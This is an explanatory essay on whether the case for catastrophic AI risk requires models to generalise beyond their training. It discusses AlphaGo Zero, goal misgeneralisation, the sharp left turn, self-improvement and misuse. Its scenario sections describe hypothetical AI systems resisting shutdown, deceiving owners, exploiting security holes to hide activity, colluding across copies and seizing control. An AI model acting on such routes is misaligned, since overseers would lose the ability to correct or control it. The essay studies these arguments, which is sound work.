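# Does the case for catastrophic AI risk depend on models gaining capabilities beyond their training?

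## What "beyond their training" can mean

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to produce new text. They are the core of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and increasingly of AI agents, which operate software with little supervision. Researchers, company heads and governments disagree about whether these systems, or their successors, could cause a catastrophe. Some critics of the warnings hold that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which only recombines its training data, joining word patterns by probability without reference to meaning. A few of them cite this limit as a reason not to fear catastrophe. For example, the University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), a press release on experiments by researchers in Bath and Darmstadt, says that language models cannot learn independently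 or acquire new skills, "meaning they pose no existential threat to humanity".

People who fear a catastrophe give two replies to the objection that AI can only repeat what humans already know. Some reject the claim itself. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training on human text sets no fundamental limit on what a model can learn. Others reply that AI could be dangerous even if the claim were true. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe a chatbot that invents nothing but explains to a terrorist what experts already know about deadly pathogens. They also expect later systems to supply techniques that appear nowhere on the internet, so the two replies are compatible.

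The critic's conclusion is about existential risk, which is narrower than catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covers any harm on a vast scale, while existential risk is the risk of extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an existential risk as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. The Black Death, which by their figure killed 200 million people, was catastrophic, but humanity recovered. The Bath press release acknowledges that people can misuse language models for purposes such as fake news and fraud, and Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, adds that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". Even if the critic is right that there is no existential threat, that would not settle whether a model with no new skills could help someone kill a great many people.

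### How developers make a model

What lies beyond a model's training depends on what the training contained. The technical term for this is the training distribution, which is the range of examples and tasks on which developers trained the model, along with their frequencies. Each stage of modern training makes this distribution harder to describe.

The first stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word of a text. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives the example of a hospital report that breaks off after "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". Suppose the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70 percent and "normal" 20 percent, and the next word is "normal". The usual measure of the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual word, which is about 1.6 here and would have been 0.36 if the next word had been "elevated".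 The training algorithm then changes each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, by a tiny amount to make "normal" slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, pre-training runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

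*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* uses the hospital example to argue that the predictor has a harder job than the doctor, who only wrote down a laboratory result. This describes the task correctly, but it doesn't show how well any given model does it. At this stage the training distribution is a single kind of thing, a body of text, though nobody has read it all and many companies do not disclose what is in it.

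A pre-trained model continues documents, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore use instruction tuning, which trains the model on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good answers. The training distribution then has two parts, and it is unclear whether a task that appears once in an old web forum, but never among the instructions, counts as one the model was trained on. Some of the examples are synthetic. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", sometimes as few as 1,000 of them, and may know little about the teacher's own training data. An instruction-tuned model is also good at in-context learning, which means doing a task from examples or instructions in the prompt with no change to its weights. The interpretation of the Bath and Darmstadt experiments depends on whether a skill that needs such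 a prompt counts as new.

Reinforcement learning makes the biggest difference to what counts as training data, because the model generates the examples instead of people collecting them in advance. The model tries tasks, and the training algorithm strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring rule, but the attempts depend on the model's current weights, which change with every update. The resulting data can contain solutions that no person ever wrote. Even if such a model recombines its training data, as a critic might say, much of that data is the model's own successful work.

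Development continues after release. Developers connect models to web search and other tools, keep fine-tuning them, and let them generate long chains of intermediate reasoning before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training (everything after the first stage) and from extra computation at the time of use. "It predicts the next word" therefore describes the first stage of training, but is a poor guide to where recent abilities come from. The report also notes that most developers do not track or disclose whether test questions were in the training data. As a result, outsiders usually cannot prove whether a good answer came from memory.

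### Four meanings of a new capability

The strictest meaning is out-of-distribution generalisation, in which a trained model succeeds at tasks or in situations unlike those in its training distribution. To show it, a researcher must know that distribution, keep the model's weights fixed and test it on something that differs in a way that matters. An addition problem with new numbers is only trivially different. Critics often distinguish interpolation (answering between known examples) from extrapolation (answering outside their range), but researchers dispute the precise definitions of both.

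An emergent ability is one that appears in larger models without anyone having trained for it or predicted it from smaller ones. The training data may still contain examples of the task. If sums occur throughout the web text that models are trained on, and small models get them wrong but a much larger one gets them right, the ability is emergent. The term is used loosely, so two people arguing about emergence may mean different things by it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines emergent capabilities by their unpredictability, while the University of Bath's press release describes them as the ability to complete tasks that models have never come across, which is closer to out-of-distribution generalisation.

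Superhuman performance means doing a task better than the best people, including those whose work was in the training data. Because the comparison is with human skill, a program can be superhuman at exactly the task its makers trained it to do.

Finally, a model or its successor can gain an ability through further training with new data, tasks or methods. A critic can fairly object that this doesn't go beyond training, since the ability comes from the new training. But a dangerous skill that a company trains into its next model is no less harmful to the people it is used against.

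### AlphaGo Zero, and a weakness in its relatives

The board game Go shows how much these meanings can differ. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained it to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by reinforcement learning. A sceptic could reply that it played as humans do, only more consistently, and the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book concedes that the match did not rule this out.

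The next version removed the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero, which started in 2017 from random weights and played only against itself. Its neural network takes a board position s and returns two things: a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. Before every move a search procedure uses the network in 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue and arrives at better move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the quantity

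l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalises differences from the search's stronger move choices, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which yields better games to learn from, and the loop repeats.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0. A second, larger run of 40 days and 29 million games produced a program that won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than a day of training. AlphaGo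 Zero came to play standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured variants that were new to professionals. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's own announcement, called the method "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

That claim holds for Go. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without human examples, but it played its matches on the same board and by the same rules as the millions of games DeepMind trained it on. The paper lists what one would have to replace before the program could learn another game, including the exact rules inside the search and the 19 × 19 input. Without those changes, it could not even take in a chess position. The rules of Go also automatically give an exact result for every attempt, which medicine and politics do not, and Silver and colleagues consider their approach most directly applicable to two-sided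 games in which both players see everything. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* accepts that Go is far simpler than the real world, and leaves open whether language models will ever automate science.

Other Go programs show that a program can surpass every human at a game and still fail at it when positions stop resembling those in its training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that lures its opponent into an unusual position involving a ring-shaped group of stones. It beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, even when KataGo's search made ten million visits per move. One of the paper's authors then learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo's developer added such positions to the training data, which made the attack harder, but according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially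 robust?* (2024) a modified attack still won 56 percent of games against the retrained program, in positions that are easy for a human to handle.

### One trained model and its successors

Most arguments for catastrophic risk concern systems that do not exist yet. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI was not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk on their list. One such risk is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control, but not at levels that would allow it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated that judgement in August, citing the earlier report, so the two documents count as one assessment. That assessment is based on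 models older than those now in use.

An experiment in which a trained model fails at some task therefore bears on these arguments only if we also assume that its successors will fail too. This is plausible when the failure comes from the way all such models learn, because more data and computation will not fix it. But if the model had too few examples, or no reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind, its developer can fix that in the next version.

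The last decade of AI progress gives critics reason to be careful. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) describes a test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to, such as whether the trophy or the suitcase is "too big". In 2016 the best entrants to a prize competition barely beat chance. By 2019 programs reached 90 percent, but people suspected that they exploited quirks of the questions, so researchers built a harder set meant to exclude such tricks. A 2022 language model scored 96.1 percent on the harder set, where people score 94. Researchers who compiled a set of competition mathematics problems predicted that existing methods would not reach human level, but scores rose steeply soon afterwards with only minor changes to the training and set-up.

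These are mostly cases of further training, in which a new model did what an old one could not. They do not show any single model going beyond its own data. Karnofsky cautions that test designers tend to choose problems that are neither easy nor out of reach for current systems, and that such problems are the most likely to be solved soon. The fact that models have overcome past limits also does not prove that they will overcome the next one. But the record does undermine the step from "this model cannot" to "models of this kind cannot" when the critic identifies no cause of the failure that would persist in later models.

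### What a model can do and what it tends to do

All four meanings concern capability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines an AI system's capabilities as the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions, and its propensities as those it tends to display in real use. A system would need both to cause a loss of control through its own actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a third condition, which is that people deploy the system where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* finds no consensus on which capabilities and propensities are necessary, or on the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. When a person misuses a model, the harmful aim comes from the person, so the model needs only the capability and a failure to refuse.

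A model can also develop a new propensity without gaining a new capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent in a computer game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Its skill at navigating the level carried over to the new situation, but it did not use that skill to pursue the goal its designers intended.

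## Risk arguments that need capabilities beyond training

The best-known argument for existential risk from AI needs a system with both the capability to take control from humanity and a propensity to do so. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets it out as three premises before looking for holes in them:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed, which means roughly that it works towards some outcome.
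2. The outcomes that such systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most goal-directed superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because those systems could take control of it.

Grace's argument relies on new capabilities in its third premise, which has a fast and a slow version. In the fast version, AI might destroy humanity rapidly, either because it is extraordinarily good at designing technology and scheming or because it improves itself until it is. In the slow version, AI systems might gradually gain control by using their greater intelligence to acquire more power and resources than people have.

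Generalisation also matters to the premise about goal-directedness. Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". The robot could keep a house tidy, but it would not find strange new ways to do so, or reliably seek tidiness in circumstances that its rules did not cover. Grace suspects that economic pressure may favour systems more like this robot, because users do not want destructive side effects. If language models are large collections of learned reflexes, they are goal-directed only in this weak sense, and the argument fails at this premise, before the question of power arises.

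In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the case for catastrophic AI risk to two premises. AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. The first premise requires new capabilities. They use "extremely powerful" to mean having whatever capabilities it takes to threaten humanity's survival, and they consider a period of a few thousand years. Those capabilities could come from any source, including further training and methods that nobody has invented yet, so a test that shows the limits of today's language models is only weak evidence against the premise.

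Cappelen and colleagues then ask how humanity might survive, and find four main ways. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Alignment means that powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, and oversight means that people detect and disable any system that would try. Humanity dies out or loses its autonomy only if all four fail, so the risk is

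P(doom) = (1 − t)(1 − c)(1 − a)(1 − o)

where t, c, a and o are the chances of the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, each estimated on the assumption that the ones before it have failed.

The claim that models cannot go beyond their training is a reason to expect a technical plateau. A critic who is 90 percent sure of a plateau can put the risk no higher than 10 percent, and giving each of the other three ways humanity might survive a 50 percent chance would lower it to 1.25 percent. To conclude that there is no existential threat, the critic would have to be almost certain of the plateau and certain that it will last. The plateau would also have to be low, because Cappelen and colleagues define it as ruling out AI that terrorists could use to destroy humanity. They also point out that very large numbers of human-level systems might be dangerous without any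 superintelligence.

### Takeover with technology that people lack

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the fast version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their scenario, a company builds an AI that is far better than people at science, engineering and planning, but its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. More resources and protection from shutdown help with almost any goal, so the AI has a reason to get humans out of the way. It uses its scientific lead to develop technology that people do not have and cannot counter. Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", addresses the objections that a program inside a computer cannot threaten anyone and that a decisive technological lead would take a long time to build. *Resources for Chapter 6*, in the book's online supplement, discusses technologies that an advanced AI might realistically develop.

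This argument requires superhuman performance. An AI that knew only what experts know could do great harm, but it could not invent something that would surprise them. Taking over the world is also much harder than winning at Go. AlphaGo Zero had to beat one opponent at a time, with the same pieces on both sides, while an AI trying to take over the world would have to outdo everyone who resisted it and would start with none of their factories or armies.

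Some risk arguments assume that an AI becomes superhuman at engineering. Whether they also need out-of-distribution generalisation depends on how the AI acquires that skill. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go by training on Go, and a developer could try to train a system on engineering in the same way. But feedback would be slow, because a new drug or machine has to be tested in a laboratory before anyone can tell how good it is. The AI would either learn only as fast as experiments can be run, or reason from existing knowledge to designs that work with little testing, which is much closer to generalising out of distribution.

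Researchers disagree about how far reasoning can replace experiments. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, expects that an AI will struggle to extend its competence to a new field without gathering new data there, as human scientists do. Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, thinks judgement matters more than the amount of data. He observes that some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and that hundreds of thousands of published papers contain data that nobody has analysed well. The differences between scientists suggest that good judgement can replace many experiments, but they don't show whether it could replace nearly all of them, and an AI planning a surprise attack would need something close to that.

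In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares guesses that some team's AI will generalise so far outside its training distribution that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and threatens the world more or less alone. It would probably need no explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the moon without having evolved to build rockets. His argument depends on out-of-distribution generalisation as well as superhuman performance. It does not strictly depend on an emergent ability, but an ability that nobody predicted would leave less time to prepare.

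Soares discusses the objection that a larger organisation, perhaps a government, would already have an AI nearly as good and would stop any single system from taking control of the future. He answers that humans surpassed other animals abruptly, and can now fly much faster and carry much more cargo than they can. His opponents reply that evolution was not optimising very intelligently, or that the human advantage came from culture, which an AI's opponents would also have. Soares does not take the exchange further, so his case for a sudden and overwhelming lead rests largely on one historical example, though the slow version of Grace's third premise does not need such a lead.

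The case for catastrophe needs more than superhuman capability. In *Defending Alignment*, a reply to *AI Survival Stories*, Rory Svarc disputes the step from AIs coming into conflict with people to AIs destroying humanity. He argues that nation states also pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict with people, but that these facts alone are a poor reason to think a very powerful state would destroy humanity. Svarc grants that power is useful for most goals. A father wants some power and resources so that he can look after his children, but it does not follow that more power is always in his interest. The takeover argument requires the stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI would do best overall by pursuing power even if this destroyed humanity. Svarc finds no defence of that claim in *AI Survival Stories*. His objection does not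 depend on the limits of training, so it would apply even to models that generalise extremely well.

### Skill that carries over without the intended goal

An AI can end up with the wrong goal even when its developers reward it for the right behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use that term for a system that did well in training and then competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. A standard example is an agent trained to play CoinRun, a two-dimensional game in which it had to jump over walls and gaps and avoid enemies, that ignored the coin after researchers moved it. Benjamin Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, reports that by the end of training the agent collected the coin about 95 percent of the time. But the coin lay at the right-hand end of every training level, so running to the right-hand wall earned the same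 reward as getting the coin, and the agent could not learn from the training data which of the two its designers wanted.

Shah and colleagues describe the general problem using two possible settings of a model's weights that both give good results on the training data but give different results on the test data. Training may arrive at either. This becomes goal misgeneralisation if the model still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. They attribute a goal to it if its behaviour, with no further tuning, already amounts to doing that task well. The definition does not require the model to have a desire or an internal picture of its goal.

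Another agent in their paper had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert program that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a program that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties. Its skill therefore led to a worse score than doing nothing, which usually earns about zero.

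Language models can fail in a similar way. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then works out a sum. Gopher handled new sums with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output the question "What's 6?"

The argument from goal misgeneralisation depends on out-of-distribution generalisation, but only a modest amount. The CoinRun agent used a skill it had practised, in levels that differed from its training levels in the position of a coin. It needed no emergent or superhuman ability. A catastrophe would require a far more powerful skill and a far more harmful unintended goal, and these experiments cannot show that either will happen.

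These examples also provide little evidence of how common the problem is. Cappelen and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues' paper when they argue that present alignment methods are inadequate, and Svarc objects that its examples are too weak to support that claim. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of the examples to produce the effect, and in one case they know how to fix it. That case is a game in which an agent collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, the agent kept collecting shields when the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters, and behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200 steps.

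More varied training works if the developer knows what to vary. Plaut argues that nobody can cover every situation in the real world, which also keeps changing. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Plaut therefore wants agents to notice unfamiliar situations and ask for help. In CoinRun, several established methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random, perhaps because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtle change. The agent did better when it asked whenever it was unsure of its next move. A small fixed chance of asking at every step also worked better, but only because running to the wrong place does no damage in that game.

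### The sharp left turn

Soares predicts that the same pattern will appear in much stronger systems, and he calls this the sharp left turn. He imagines a team that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems pursue goals that the team describes in English, allow certain characters to remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system begins to generalise far beyond its training. It keeps the habits that help it think accurately, such as not persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely, but it is no longer willing to be shut down, because staying on would help it achieve almost any goal.

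Soares argues that training in accurate thinking would last because many different tasks teach the same lessons, and a simple logical structure underlies them. He expects training in goals to fail because a system can apply those lessons to any goal, and nothing pulls it towards the one its makers prefer. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky argues that training penalises the wrong predictions a false belief leads to, but does not penalise a goal that fits every test case and goes wrong elsewhere. Soares's main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but when people became clever enough to understand this, they did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms.

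The sharp left turn requires the most demanding form of out-of-distribution generalisation, in which a single system becomes able to reshape the world in fields far from anything it trained on. Soares is describing intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees lack. He says he does not mean an AI that rewrites itself.

Pope replies that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. What other animals learn during their lives dies with them, and only their genes reach the next generation. Once humans had culture, they could pass on part of what they learned. Pope estimates the effect by supposing that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one update per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI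 developers have no comparable loss of learning to fix, because they put most of their computation into one large training run instead of millions of small ones that they throw away.

Pope also thinks that humans became competent in so many fields because science kept expanding their "training data". If so, evolution is no reason to expect a sudden jump in generality without a matching expansion of the data. His view is close to that of critics who say models are bound by their training, but his conclusion is about the speed of progress, and he does not deny the danger. He considers fast progress possible if AI systems do AI research or gather their own data.

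Byrnes answers that Pope has explained only how ideas spread, and that people also select the ideas that make sense and build on them without any obvious limit. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens will come out knowing more mathematics, even with no new data. New knowledge of this kind also changes the situation in which a creature acts. Humans invented options, from ice cream to hormonal contraception, that did not exist while evolution was shaping their desires. An AI that could do the same would put itself in situations outside its training distribution.

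Byrnes wrote when OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, was new. He held that no publicly available model could generate, select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree. A person who spots a mistaken belief can drop it for good, but the models could not, because what they worked out during use did not change their weights. He also pointed out that software can check a proof exactly, while law, business and military strategy have no such checker. Models have made mathematical discoveries since then, so his first claim may be out of date. But mathematics has the best automatic checks, so these discoveries are weaker evidence about the other fields, in which a takeover would also require ability.

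The other half of Soares's forecast is that alignment will not keep up. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the opposite, because recognising a good outcome is easier than bringing it about. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores its answers and is often just a small addition to a much larger model. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. Uncertainty about values is also easier to handle than uncertainty about how to act. A system that does not know whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad and usually lose little, but caution does not help a system that does not know how to reach an outcome. Millidge adds that language models learn human values from ordinary text, where people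 discuss them constantly, and that the models' ethical judgements are not obviously worse than ours.

Soares had already said that he would not count such judgements as much evidence either way. A model that answers moral questions well may understand what people value without being motivated by it, much as people understand natural selection without trying to maximise their descendants. The distinction is fair, and Millidge's examples mostly concern understanding. But it makes the sharp left turn hard to test in advance, which Soares calls an inconvenient property of his view. Millidge concedes that he does not fully understand how to instil values in a system, and that a strong model optimising directly against a weaker reward model could find and exploit its flaws.

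There is some experimental evidence that alignment can weaken as tasks become less like the training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from a method that trains a model on selected documents between the first and last stages of training. Models trained on aligned documents behaved differently from models trained on misaligned ones on tests close to that training, but the difference disappeared on less similar tests, and the two groups scored similarly on realistic chat and agent tasks. This counts against assuming that good behaviour will spread to new situations by itself. The result is not a small-scale sharp left turn, because the effect of the misaligned documents faded too and the comparison did not involve a leap in capability.

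### AI that improves AI

The argument from self-improvement concerns a series of systems. Cappelen and colleagues give it in outline: once AI reaches a roughly human level, people can use it to improve AI, and each improvement also increases the rate at which further improvements come. A simple equation shows what this assumes. Let A be the research ability of AI systems, and suppose that it grows at the rate

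dA/dt = kAᵖ

where k is a constant. If p equals 1, ability doubles at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. If p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. But if p is less than 1, because good ideas become harder to find or experiments need chips that take years to build, each doubling takes longer, even though AI is doing the research. So it is not enough for the argument that AI can improve AI. The improvements have to outweigh the growing difficulty of making more.

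Of the four meanings of a new capability, this argument relies on the one in which the capability comes from further training. The first model in the series has to do AI research about as well as the people who do it now. A developer can train a model for that, so the first model does not have to surpass its training. The fast version of Grace's case requires the end result to be superhuman, but no single system has to make the leap that Soares describes.

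Could ordinary research skill carry the process that far? Pope, for a different purpose, lists eleven advances that had recently improved AI systems. Several are refinements, such as tuning a model's settings better, training more than once on good text, and storing numbers less precisely to save memory. A competent system that ran many experiments could plausibly find more like these. AI research also suits reinforcement learning better than most sciences do, because a training run produces scores that a computer can read, although large runs are slow and expensive. Another item on Pope's list, a proposed replacement for the attention mechanism used in today's language models, is closer to a new idea.

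If present methods have a ceiling, getting past it will require new ideas. Some people who expect a technical plateau argue that no amount of scaling will teach language models to plan, and that human-level AI requires a fundamentally different design. Others expect a shortage of human text, and doubt that models can learn well from text written by other models. If they are right, ordinary research would make existing models cheaper and somewhat better, but would then stop producing gains. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may shape the next few decades more than the next few millennia. That reply suits the long period they consider, but it is much weaker when applied to the models now in development.

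AI that does part of the research may not speed it up much. Suppose AI did a quarter of the work instantly while people did the rest at their old pace. The research would then take three quarters as long, making it only about 1.33 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.75). To speed research up a lot, AI would have to do nearly all of the work or help people do their share faster.

Judgement may be one of the hardest parts of AI research to automate. Byrnes's distinction between producing ideas and selecting the ones that make sense applies here too. A computer can read the score of a finished training run, but somebody has to decide which ideas are worth an expensive run and whether a higher score means the new method is really better.

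Ordinary research skill plus further training could therefore be enough for AI to speed up AI research. To run the process without people, AI would also have to supply the judgement, and the main open question in this argument is whether more training of the same kind can provide it. Pope expects even a fast version of this process to be less abrupt than the human leap, and thinks developers can study the risks on current systems. He is more worried about AI systems that keep refining their own training data, because data shapes a model's values more than its architecture does, and repeated rounds could move those values away from human ones.

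### If models generalise poorly

If the critics are right that trained models succeed only on tasks and in situations close to their training, the sharp left turn, in which one system leaps far beyond its training, would not happen. The wider takeover argument would survive, but the takeover would be slower. Developers could still build superhuman systems one field at a time, wherever experiments or automatic checks provide enough feedback, and those systems could gain power gradually, as Grace describes. People would have more time to notice and respond.

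Goal misgeneralisation would be a much less plausible route to takeover if an agent's skills broke down as soon as its surroundings changed, because the agent would get stuck, like the one with the upside-down view. Such an agent can still cause deadly accidents without coming any closer to controlling humanity. Plaut mentions a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian, partly because it could not identify someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk.

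The self-improvement argument would be weakened the least, since models can be trained to do AI research. But progress would spread less easily from one field to another. A model that excelled at designing other models would not therefore understand biology or military strategy, and its successors would need data and practice in each.

Safety training has to generalise as well. Developers teach language models to refuse dangerous requests, and Plaut points out that this protects people only if the refusals carry over to requests deliberately worded to get round them. A model that generalises poorly may not recognise such a request as dangerous, and may answer it using what it learned in training.

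## Risk arguments that need only trained abilities

Some arguments for catastrophic AI risk need only abilities that models learn in training, such as explaining a known poison or handling invoices as well as a clerk. In these arguments, the danger comes from the number of copies of a model, the intentions of users, the amount of work that people hand over, or the human behaviour that models imitate.

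### Defeat by numbers

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. He leaves aside why they would attack and asks only whether they would win. The argument has four premises:

1. Someone builds an AI that can do any job that a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. Running this AI costs far less than training it, so its owner can run a huge number of copies.
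3. The copies work together against humanity.
4. They secure computers that people cannot shut down, and gather resources from there.

The second premise rests on a calculation. Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation such a system would need, and he imagines the AI arriving around 2036. Training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation that went into training would therefore run one copy for

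10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years, or 317 million copies running for one year each. The copies would equal about 6 percent of the roughly 5 billion working-age people Karnofsky counts, which is within his range of 5 to 10 percent.

The arithmetic is right, and the estimate is conservative in two ways. First, copies can work without sleeping. If a person works 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, 317 million copies working nonstop at the same pace do the work of about 1.4 billion people. Second, the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. Hardware that finished training in three months must be four times as powerful as hardware that needed a year, so it could run almost 1.3 billion copies at a time.

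The inputs are much less certain. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of the Cotra report's central estimate, and changing only that input to match the report reduces the number of copies to 32 million. He notes that using the report's central estimates throughout would give more copies, but at a later date.

Estimates based on today's language models are far smaller. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) and generation takes about two, so the computation used to train a model could generate about three times as much text as the model was trained on. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, the same computation could generate 45 trillion, enough for about 140,000 copies to work for a year if each needs ten tokens per second. Karnofsky's figure is more than 2,000 times larger. Reinforcement learning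 narrows the gap because it adds to the computation used in training without increasing the computation needed to generate each token, but models that reason at length also use more tokens on every task.

A workforce of 140,000 is the size of one large company and isn't a threat through numbers alone, so on these figures the argument depends on the workforce growing. Karnofsky calls his number a starting point and expects the copies to earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip. That is plausible for an AI that can do any remote job, since its owner would have good reason to pay for more of it. But this growth takes time, during which people can see how many copies there are and what they are doing.

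People could also switch the computers off, but Karnofsky answers that the copies would behave well until they had somewhere safe to go, much as rebels avoid isolated uprisings that are sure to fail. They might use money, deception or threats to get people to rent servers for them. They might exploit security holes in their owner's systems to appear to be doing ordinary work while they did something else. They might defend a piece of territory if armies had already given them drones to operate. He thinks keeping the number of copies low would not remove the danger, because unused computing power would be available everywhere. One AI that broke into a few servers could copy itself, hire people and start earning money.

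The third premise is the weakest, and Karnofsky assumes it for the sake of argument. Copies of one model share the same weights but can be given opposing tasks, so a copy that guards a server and one that tries to break into it may differ only in their instructions. To turn on humanity together, they would need a common goal that overrides those instructions. Goal misgeneralisation is one possible source of such a goal. Humans, by contrast, would nearly all be on the same side, unlike in a civil war.

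Even so, the argument removes one common reason for dismissing AI risk. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay that includes a reply to Karnofsky, observes that many people reject AI risk because its scenarios involve feats such as developing advanced nanotechnology overnight. Karnofsky's scenario doesn't require such feats, because each of his AI copies could do the work of an ordinary programmer, trader or recruiter, and a developer could train it for those jobs.

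### Existing knowledge in more hands

The misuse argument requires only one copy of a model and one malicious person. Its premises are that some people want to kill on a vast scale, that they have failed so far because they lacked skill, and that a model can supply that skill from what experts already know. The simplest case is Hendrycks and colleagues' example of a chatbot that explains known pathogens to a terrorist. Jeff Alstott gives another in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a discussion among five experts at the American policy research institute. He worries about the return of smallpox. Smallpox has already existed, so an attacker would not need a model to invent anything. Alstott says the barriers to biological weapons have historically been information and knowledge.

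*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) recounts how the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, first predicted an apocalypse and later tried to cause one. The cult began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with real scientific expertise. By one historian's account, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands. Nielsen fears that AI will increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

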